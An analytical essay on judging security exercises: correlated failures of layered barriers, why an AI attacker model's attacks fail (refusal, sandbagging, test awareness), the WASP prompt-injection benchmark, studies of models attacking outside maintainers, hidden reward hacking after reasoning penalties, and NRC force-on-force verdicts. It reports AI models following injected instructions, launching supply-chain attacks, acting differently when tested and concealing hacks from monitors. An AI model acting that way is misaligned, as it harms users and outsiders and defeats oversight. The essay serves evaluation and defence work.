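For very rare failures, the rule requires an impractical number of tests. To show that a control misses fewer than one attack in a million, a red team would need about three million attacks to reach the control without a breach. Organizations usually hope to avoid this much testing by putting several barriers in a row and multiplying their miss rates, but that works only if the barriers fail independently, which they often don't.

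### Two barriers with the same blind spots

Suppose two barriers each stop 90 percent of attacks. Each misses 10 percent, and 10 percent of 10 percent is 1 percent, so together they seem to stop 99 percent.

This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one barrier is just as likely as any other attack to get past the other. In general, the share of attacks that pass both barriers is the share that pass one, multiplied by the share of *those* that also pass the other. If both barriers have the same blind spots, every attack that passes one also passes the other, so 10 percent get through and the second barrier adds no protection. If the blind spots don't overlap, nothing gets through.

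Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *r* between the misses. For two barriers that each miss 10 percent of attacks, the share of attacks that passes both is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises that share from 1 percent to 3.7 percent.

Correlated misses also complicate the rule of three. If each of two barriers has stopped 30 attacks out of 30, the upper limit on each barrier's miss rate is about 10 percent, and multiplying the limits gives 1 percent for the pair. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining limits this way compounds their pessimism, so for independent barriers 1 percent is more cautious than an ordinary 95 percent limit. If the barriers have the same blind spots, 1 percent is too low, because the limit for the pair is still about 10 percent.

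#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This should make failures extremely rare as long as the versions don't fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

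Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults every time. The 27 programs then ran on one million more random inputs. For each input, Knight and Leveson compared 241 results from each program with those from a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

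Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs also failed on all of them. If the two programs failed independently, their failure rates would imply fewer than one shared failure in a million inputs. The two programmers were at universities about 2,000 miles apart, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

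Knight and Leveson thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

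The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The general point doesn't depend on the experiment's exact numbers. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable software, no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence.

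The question has become practical again because AI models have made programs easy to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same software. A company could now have a model write five monitors in a day. If the same model writes all five, or the company tests them all on the same sample attacks, multiplying their miss rates would be unwise.

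#### Counting the attacks that both barriers miss

The company can test its own barriers much as Knight and Leveson tested programs. It would run both barriers on the same attacks and compare the number that both miss with the number predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Both barriers have to check every attack, so the first one must record its result without blocking anything. The red team would do this on a copy of the system.

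Suppose the red team runs 300 working attacks and each barrier misses 30. Multiplying the two 10 percent miss rates gives 1 percent, or three attacks that get past both. If 12 do, the pair misses 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 7 percent. Even the low end is twice the 1 percent the company would have reported.

The 12 attacks are also the most useful to study. If ten of them hide the harmful code in configuration files, which neither barrier reads, the company should extend one barrier to read those files. A third barrier that doesn't read them either would still miss all ten.

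## Exercises in which the attacker is an AI model

All of these calculations assume that the attacker is trying to succeed. That is usually a safe assumption with professional penetration testers, but an AI model may refuse the task, deliberately do it badly, or behave differently once it detects that it is being tested.

What a failed attack means also depends on what the organizers want from the model. A company testing its monitor tells the model to attack, so a refusal leaves the monitor untested. Researchers who want to know whether a model would attack without instructions hope for a refusal. In tests of prompt injection, a person writes the attack and an AI agent carries it out against its own user.

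### Five reasons a model's attack fails

Suppose the company has an AI model write harmful software changes to test its monitor, and most of the changes don't work. The model may lack the skill, or it may refuse. It may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or recognize the test and change its behavior. A fault in the software that runs the test could also prevent the model's commands from taking effect.

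| Reason | In the transcript | With the monitor off | Across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | Sincere attempts with wrong steps or forgotten instructions | Still fails | Fails in varied ways, mostly at the hard steps |
| Refuses | A plain refusal, or a harmless change in place of the harmful one | Still refuses | Refusal rate shifts with the wording of the request |
| Deliberately underperforms | Often looks like ordinary mistakes | Still fails, but succeeds at a harmless task of equal difficulty | Success rate jumps when the model has a reason to do well |
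| Recognizes the test | Remarks about fake data or about being evaluated, or nothing at all | Behaves the same way, because the setting still looks like a test | Behavior changes as the setting becomes more realistic |
| Faulty test software | Rejected commands, formatting errors, tools that return nothing | Still fails, often at the same step | Same error each time, and usually for other models too |

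All five problems also occur with the monitor off, so a positive control will show that something is wrong with the attack. The organizers need the transcripts and the repeated runs to find out what it is.

Exercise teams should compare how often the model refuses with the monitor on and with it off. If it refuses more often with the monitor on, before the monitor has done anything, it has probably noticed the monitor. The extra refusals are real deterrence if the monitor would be just as visible in daily use, but an artifact of the exercise if the model noticed the monitor only because a test script named it.

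*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (April 2026), describes tests of whether four leading models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused the work. A model that openly refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it quietly, so the result covers fewer tasks than the researchers set.

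It is hard to prevent an AI model from recognizing a test. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of publications by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes an experiment in which the institute put an AI agent in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

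Faulty test software can produce failures that look like a lack of skill. In the July 2026 incident, when an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, AISI had set up the evaluation tasks incorrectly. According to Cyber Daily, the tasks had no apparent solution, and AISI said this pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. Anyone who counted only solved tasks would have underestimated the models, which were capable enough to target people outside the test.

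Even a large search of transcripts can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

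### Separating "can't" from "won't"

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest of the five to detect because a competent model can fake a plausible mistake. A useful check is to give the model a harmless task that needs the same skills. The company could reuse the change that sends out shop opening hours instead of customers' passwords.

Suppose the model writes 50 harmless changes and 45 of them work. It then gets 50 requests for the harmful version, with the monitor off, and succeeds at only 18. The transcripts show that it openly refused 20 requests and that the test software garbled a command in two other attempts. That leaves 28 apparently sincere attempts, of which 10 failed.

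At the harmless task's failure rate of 10 percent, about three of those 28 attempts would have failed. The other seven failures are too many to be chance, so a lack of general skill probably doesn't explain them. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have recognized the test. The harmful version may also be harder than the harmless one, perhaps because the password database needs an extra permission. A programmer could check this by trying to complete the 10 failed attempts by hand.

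The company could also give the model a reason to do well, for example by saying that a good score will help protect customers. If the success rate rises sharply, the model already had the skill. If it doesn't, the company still can't rule out sandbagging, because a sandbagging model may not respond to that reason.

### The WASP benchmark

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a lack of skill can protect a system. It tested web agents, AI models that click and type in a browser on a user's behalf. The agents worked on private copies of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and of a Reddit-like forum.

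In each test, a user asks the agent to do something simple, such as comment on a post. An attacker has left a message on the page telling the agent to do something else first, such as delete the user's project or change the email address on the account. The attacker can post text like any other visitor but has no other control over the site. The researchers wrote 21 goals for the attacker and checked that each was achievable. They combined each goal with two user requests and two styles of message, for a total of 84 tests per agent.

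Each test had two scores. An AI judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attacker's message had diverted the agent from its user's request. A separate program checked the final state of the site to see whether the attack had achieved its goal.

| Agent and defense | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's request completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, trained to give web text low priority | 86% | 17% | 70% |
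| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no defense | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, no defense | 32% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, warned to ignore instructions in web pages | 17% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defense | 35% | 2% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to give web text low priority | 54% | 0% | 30% |

Across all the setups, messages diverted the agents in 17 to 86 percent of tests, but the attackers reached their goals in at most 17 percent. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence".

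In the two rows for GPT-4o-mini, the count of completed attacks could mislead an organization into crediting the special training. Attackers succeeded in two of the 84 tests without a defense and in none with the training. But the trained agent followed the attacker's instructions more often than the undefended one, and it completed only 30 percent of its own user's requests. It seems to have been bad at completing tasks in general, including the attacker's. The two setups also connected the agent to the browser in different ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

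The warning given to GPT-4o is better supported. With it, the number of tests in which the agent was diverted fell from 27 to 14, and the agent completed slightly more of its user's requests. Completed attacks also fell, from one to none, but that change is too small to be evidence on its own.

To find out why so many diverted agents failed, the researchers read GPT-4o's transcripts and labeled each action by whether it helped the attacker, the user or neither. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the message helped the attacker. Sometimes it later returned to the user's request, but often it clicked on something irrelevant while its written reasoning still described the attacker's goal. This second pattern is good evidence that it lacked the skill to carry out the attack.

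Some messages put the attacker's instructions inside a link. These diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 81 percent of tests but never led to a completed attack. The researchers suggest that the full link may not have fitted in the screenshots Claude worked from, in which case Claude followed the link without reading the instructions. In another setup, o1 failed because it didn't write its commands in the format the test software required. The researchers noticed this in the transcripts and excluded that setup, whose results would have made o1 look far safer than it was.

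The 17 percent maximum is also an average over the two message styles. With plain-text messages, attackers using o1 succeeded in 10 of 42 tests, or 24 percent. The paper gives 29.4 percent for a second o1 setup, but this is probably a misprint, because no whole number of successes in 42 tests produces it. Nine successes, or 21.4 percent, would fit that setup's overall result.

OpenAI and Anthropic released all five models between May 2024 and February 2025, so the completion rates are a poor guide to current agents. Even among these models, the gap between diversion and completion was smaller for o1, the most capable. Attackers completed 14 of the 72 tests in which they diverted o1 (19 percent), compared with three of 36 (8 percent) in GPT-4o's most vulnerable setup.

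### The same zero for different reasons

Recent models can carry out much longer attacks than deleting a project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges modeled on AISI's July incident. Each model had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model launched a supply-chain attack on outsiders, tampering with software that other people would install, though no model had instructions to do so. They also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to find out why some stopped.

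| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
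| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their scores support different predictions about what would happen under easier conditions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had met or expected an obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, and it might well go further without that obstacle. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be wrong or outside its task, and easier conditions wouldn't change that reason.

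OpenAI's next two models did go further, at 7 and then 32 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the increase. The newer models may also have attacked because they thought nothing was real. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent. Opus 4.8's 8 percent may be too low, because that model often ran out of room for text before it finished.

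Opus 5.5's zero also has a competing explanation, which is that the model may have suspected a test. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of its runs that it might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to its intended aims and limits. The newer Claude models wrote this much more often. The researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

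A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may attack more freely and look worse than it would in real use, while one that suspects researchers are checking its conduct may hold back and look better. Because these suspicions can skew the results in opposite directions, organizers should search transcripts for each one separately.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

A model's stated reason for an attack may not be its real reason. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise, though they were real. If this belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reruns.

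The researchers used compaction, a feature of long AI tasks. When a model's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers made a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer of the software project was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced all the responses, so nobody was at risk.

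In separate runs from the same summaries, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But in the runs where it resumed the task, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. Its mistaken belief fails the but-for test because the attack went ahead without it.

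An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 4 to 30 percent, which is still worrying for a model told not to attack.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all of them versions of Claude. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of the simulation for its results to be useful.

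A red team that asks its AI attacker why it stopped should treat the answer as a hypothesis. If the model answers that the target was off limits, the red team can rerun the attempt with the target clearly permitted. If the model still stops, something else caused the stop.

In the replays, the models sometimes suspected that they were in a simulation, and an order in a summary is less prominent than one in the original instructions, where an operator would normally put it. Järviniemi and colleagues believe their main findings hold despite these weaknesses. The replays explain only why the model attacked. The attack failed because the maintainer rejected the code, and changing what the model knew can't show how reliably a maintainer would do that again.

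Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off, so they can't have kept the other 34 runs within bounds.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

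Most of these checks depend on what a model writes while it works, and training can change that without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. Google was penalizing a model for reward hacking, or getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. It meant to base the penalty on the model's answers but mistakenly applied it to the model's written reasoning as well.

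Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the later 126. The number of hidden hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while someone who tracked only the hacking terms would have reported a large improvement.

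This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any production model. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused their absence in the first run.

If a model's written reasoning never mentions sandbagging or being in a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not sandbag or suspect a test. The red team should score what the model did, such as the files it changed and the code it submitted, and use the written reasoning mainly to explain those actions. Similarly, if a monitor that reads a model's reasoning raises fewer alerts after a round of training, the company should check a sample of the model's finished work before concluding that the model's behavior has improved.

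### The same question in risk assessments

AI developers face a version of this problem when they assess the risk from their own models. If a model has caused no catastrophe, the developer has to work out whether it was unable to cause one, was not inclined to, or was stopped by a safeguard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's answers to this question.

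*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low, though not zero. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR's main worry was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without the tests revealing it. METR considered this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

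METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it relies on different evidence. The reviewers thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehavior. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

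Weeks without an incident are some evidence of safety, but nobody knows how many attacks, if any, the model attempted in that time. If it never tried to cause harm, its record reveals little about what would have stopped it. Public use may not be the most important setting to examine, since Anthropic considers catastrophic harm more likely to come from its models' use inside the company.

The third review covered models as they stood in July 2026, including Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the new rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They did not think Anthropic had come close to confidently ruling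 out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

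Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is partly an argument from incapacity. It also argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, and the company's alignment tests. For misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain situations, Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe.

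Anthropic is less confident about the worst case, rating its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that capabilities and inclinations change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic and METR therefore agreed on the rating but gave different reasons for it. If METR is right, the rating depends mainly on the models not becoming much more capable, whereas Anthropic's reasoning implies that alignment and safeguards contribute enough for the rating to still hold if the models become somewhat more capable. METR's reviewers were more independent, but Anthropic knows its own systems better. Neither had seen the safeguards tested against a highly capable model that was determined to get past them.

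### Why safety from incapacity expires

A model's inability to cause harm is a legitimate reason to call a system safe. UK AISI's list of publications includes a 2024 template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. Such an argument doesn't depend on whether the model would attempt one. But each new model may be capable enough to remove this protection, and the system's past record can't show how much protection would remain.

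Suppose an AI attacker produces a working attack in only 2 percent of its attempts. If the company's monitor misses half of those attacks, 1 percent of attempts end in a breach. If it misses only one in 20, 0.1 percent do. In either case, a series of 100 attempts could easily pass without a breach.

If a new model produces working attacks 60 percent of the time, the breach rate rises to 30 percent with the bad monitor and 3 percent with the good one. The monitors already differed in quality, but the earlier model produced too few working attacks to reveal it.

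To avoid this surprise, the company can have skilled people write the attacks, or fix the ones the AI model gets wrong, so that plenty of working attacks reach the monitor now. If a safety claim depends on the model lacking a skill, the company should date the claim and name the skill, so that it can test for that skill before adopting a new model.

It may have to do so often. UK AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. METR (2026), a review published in May, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought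 those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold between the two assessments, so their results don't measure progress on the same scale.

The same AI model can also later succeed at an attack it could not complete during the exercise. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve. If the company's AI attacker failed on a small budget, a criminal with the same model and more money might succeed.

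## Choosing between effective, ineffective and indeterminate verdicts

People who read an exercise's finding but not its logs can easily act on a verdict that the defense worked or failed, but some exercises support neither conclusion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civilian nuclear plants, uses a third verdict, "indeterminate," for these cases.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

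The NRC has tested power plants with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force inspections, since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each plant used to have one about every eight years, but the interval fell to three years after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In the exercises described in the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, mock attackers try to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards tries to stop them, using electronic equipment in place of live weapons, while the normal security force keeps protecting the plant. *Nuclear inSecurity* (Lochbaum, 2014) explains that the attackers may have help from one plant worker, who supplies blueprints and access. The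 guards also have an advantage, because the plant learns the date more than a month ahead.

In the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), the verdict depends on the target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or expose the spent fuel. An exercise is effective if the guards protected the target set and ineffective if the attackers simulated destroying or disabling all of it. It is indeterminate if an anomaly skewed the result so much that inspectors can't determine the outcome.

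An exercise can be indeterminate because the controllers, who run it on the ground, made a serious mistake. It can also be indeterminate if the guards won through "procedures or practices unanticipated by the design of the site protective strategy" or unanticipated by their training. The protective strategy is the plant's plan for stopping an attack, and the NRC wants to test that plan. If the guards win by doing something else, the inspectors still don't know whether the plan works.

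Through 2025, the NRC could also rate an exercise "marginal", which its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines as the defenders saving part of the target set after the attackers had simulated the loss of the rest. The definitions that took effect in January 2026 omit this verdict. Since an exercise is now ineffective only if every item in the set is lost, a partial loss would probably count as effective, with deficiencies noted.

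### Thirty-four exercises without an answer

The NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* lists 34 indeterminate exercises from 2006 to 2018. "Artificialities" is the NRC's word for exercise artifacts.

| Year | Indeterminate exercises | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4 | Too many safety or administrative pauses, poor exercise control, extreme malfunctions of simulation systems |
| 2007 | 5 | Poor exercise control, administrative pauses |
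| 2008 | 4 | Poor exercise control, administrative pauses |
| 2009 | 4 | Poor exercise control, too many administrative pauses |
| 2010 | 4 | Artificialities, poor exercise control, guards' actions, safety concerns |
| 2011 | 2 | Artificialities, exercise control |
| 2012 | 2 | Training and performance of the site's controllers |
| 2013 | 2 | Training and performance of the site's controllers |
| 2014 | 1 | A guard's position missing from the protective strategy |
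| 2015 | 4 | Practices the strategy did not anticipate, use of force inconsistent with the strategy, artificialities, other anomalies in control and performance |
| 2016 | 1 | Poor performance by controllers |
| 2017 | 0 | |
| 2018 | 1 | Artificialities, exercise control |

Guards' conduct is listed among the causes of indeterminate exercises only in 2010, 2014 and 2015, which had nine such exercises in total. The other 25 took place in years when every listed cause concerned how the exercise was run, so better preparation could have prevented most of the indeterminate results. In at least 2012, 2013 and 2016, the plant's side was at fault, which means the organization being tested was partly responsible for whether the test produced a verdict.

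The 2014 exercise is the clearest example of a defense that held for the wrong reason. The plant had planned and practiced placing a guard at a location that was not in its protective strategy. This placement led to the guards neutralizing the attackers, and the inspectors ruled the exercise indeterminate.

The plant commits to following its written strategy. If a post isn't in it, a new supervisor could reassign the guard without realizing that the plant's defense depended on that post. The exercise also couldn't show whether the strategy as written would have stopped the attackers. To find out, the plant would have had to repeat the attack with that post empty. The plant's managers might still reasonably have found the verdict harsh, since the guard was real and had rehearsed the job.

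Indeterminate exercises are a small share of the total. By Lochbaum's count, the NRC scheduled nominally 69 exercises in 2013; 2 were indeterminate, 2 didn't take place, and the attackers won 1 of the other 65. RadWaste Monitor reports 22 inspections in 2015. If each included two exercises, that year's 4 indeterminate results would be about 9 percent of the total. The NRC counted 35 exercises in 2023, of which 33 were effective, 1 ineffective and 1 indeterminate. In 2025 it counted 33, of which 30 were effective, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective and none indeterminate.

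However, defeats are just as rare, so a single indeterminate exercise can matter a great deal. Counting the one from 2023 as a defeat would double the number of defeats that year. An annual summary should therefore list indeterminate exercises separately and never count them as successes, for the same reason that a stop rate needs bounds when some attempts are censored.

### What happens after an unclear result

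Under the rules that took effect in January 2026, the follow-up depends on how much the inspectors learned.

| Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Ineffective | A new exercise run by the NRC, and a review of the plant's corrective measures |
| Indeterminate, with no usable observations | A new exercise run by the NRC |
| Indeterminate, with usable observations but several problems among the guards or a significant controller problem | The NRC observes an exercise run by the plant |
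| Indeterminate, with usable observations and more limited problems | A review of the plant's corrective measures |

This is a sensible way to save effort, but the lightest follow-up can leave the original question unanswered. The 2014 plant might qualify for that follow-up today, since its problem involved one guard's position. A review could confirm that the plant had added the post to its strategy, but not that the revised strategy would stop an attack.

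The number of exercises per inspection also affects how often the NRC has to come back. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) records a cut from three exercises to two in 2014 and from two to one in 2026. With two exercises, inspectors can usually still reach a verdict if one is indeterminate. If 5 percent of exercises are indeterminate, an inspection with one exercise has a 5 percent chance of producing no verdict. With two exercises, the chance falls to 0.25 percent if the problems are independent, but they may not be, because the same poorly trained controllers could spoil both.

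NRC staff made a similar argument in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). They wanted to return to two exercises per visit, partly to reduce repeat inspections, and warned that a single exercise may end quickly, test only a narrow line of attack, or give too much weight to artificialities. They estimated that dropping the second exercise saves only about 32 hours of inspectors' time. The commissioners nevertheless kept one exercise per inspection in *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued on April 2.

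#### Dropping the labels

The same decision changed how the NRC describes results, to focus on learning and correcting weaknesses. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that this means removing the terms "effective," "ineffective" and "indeterminate." The NRC's documents do not yet fully reflect the change. A new force-on-force procedure took effect on July 1, according to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Security* (2026), but a table of contents issued on August 28 (NRC, 2026) still lists the document that defines the three verdicts.

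The NRC staff argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over planning. TIBER-EU tests of banks also have no pass or fail result, and people who don't fear a bad grade may be more willing to discuss their mistakes. Without the labels, however, outsiders can no longer follow the results over time, and nobody can compile a table like the one for 2006 to 2018. The staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because the NRC would no longer formally determine outcomes.

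The NRC could have removed the penalty and kept the categories. Under the staff's proposal, losing an exercise would no longer count as a formal finding against the plant, and that change alone would remove much of the reason to dispute the verdict. An organization that wants its staff to speak freely can also record a verdict without attaching a punishment to it.

### Who gets credit for a blocked attack

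People who agree on what happened in an exercise may still disagree about the verdict. One view is that a layered defense should be judged as a whole, because a real attacker has to get past all of it. If an engineer catches a harmful software change that the monitor missed, the customers' passwords are as safe as if the monitor had caught it. On this view, a company that doesn't count the engineer's catch will underestimate its security and may buy protection it doesn't need.

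The opposing view is that each control should be credited only for what it does itself. The monitor costs money, and its owners need to know whether it does anything. Crediting it with the engineer's work would hide a broken control until the engineer leaves or gets too busy to read every change.

Both arguments are sound, but the first is about the claim that the system is effective, and the second is about the claim that the control is. An exercise can therefore end with a verdict of effective for the system and ineffective for the control under test, and the finding should report both.

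It is harder to decide which barriers the system can count, a question also disputed in the nuclear industry. In *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response* (2019), NRC staff looked for ways to give plants credit for what their operators and the police would do in an attack. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC now allows owners of new reactors to rely on local police in place of their own security forces.

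A barrier other than the tested control can reasonably count toward the system's verdict if it is designed to stop this kind of attack, maintained, and present in real use, but luck and artifacts of the exercise do not count.

| What stopped the attack | Does it count for the system? |
|---|---|
| An engineer who must read every change before release | Yes, if the company keeps the job filled and the engineer has time to do it |
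| Local police | Only if they have agreed to respond, practice with the plant, and can arrive before the attackers finish |
| The guard in the 2014 exercise | Not until the plant adds the post to its strategy and keeps it staffed |
| The sanctions filter in the Bangladesh Bank theft | No, because it was built for another purpose and caught the orders by coincidence |
| A test account that expired | No, because a real attacker wouldn't have used it |

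The test gives little credit for improvisation. Good guards adapt to surprises, and plants shouldn't discourage this, but one good improvised decision is poor evidence that the next shift would make it too. If the plant trains its guards to adapt and they do well in several different exercises, the plant has designed and maintains that adaptability, so it should count. The NRC's definition allows this because it also refers to the guards' training.

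### Excuses from both sides

If the organizers can return an indeterminate verdict, the losing side has a reason to ask for one. Defenders can blame an artifact of the exercise, such as a pause that gave the attackers time to regroup, and attackers can say that the guards got lucky. Either may be right, so the organizers can't ignore such complaints.

Defenders' excuses usually distort the record more than attackers' excuses do, because defenders rarely lose. Suppose the defenders win 36 of 40 exercises, a failure rate of 10 percent. If they persuade the judges to throw out three of their four defeats, the failure rate drops to under 3 percent (1 of 37). If the attackers instead get three of the defenders' victories thrown out, the failure rate rises only to about 11 percent (4 of 37).

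The organizers should write down in advance what will void an exercise, such as a pause of more than 20 minutes or a failure of the laser equipment. They should apply the list to victories and defeats alike. If a problem comes up that isn't on the list, they can describe it to someone who doesn't know who won and ask whether it should void the result. They should also publish how many victories and defeats they threw out. The NRC's table gives causes but mostly doesn't show which side was winning, so outsiders can't tell whether its indeterminate verdicts favored either side.

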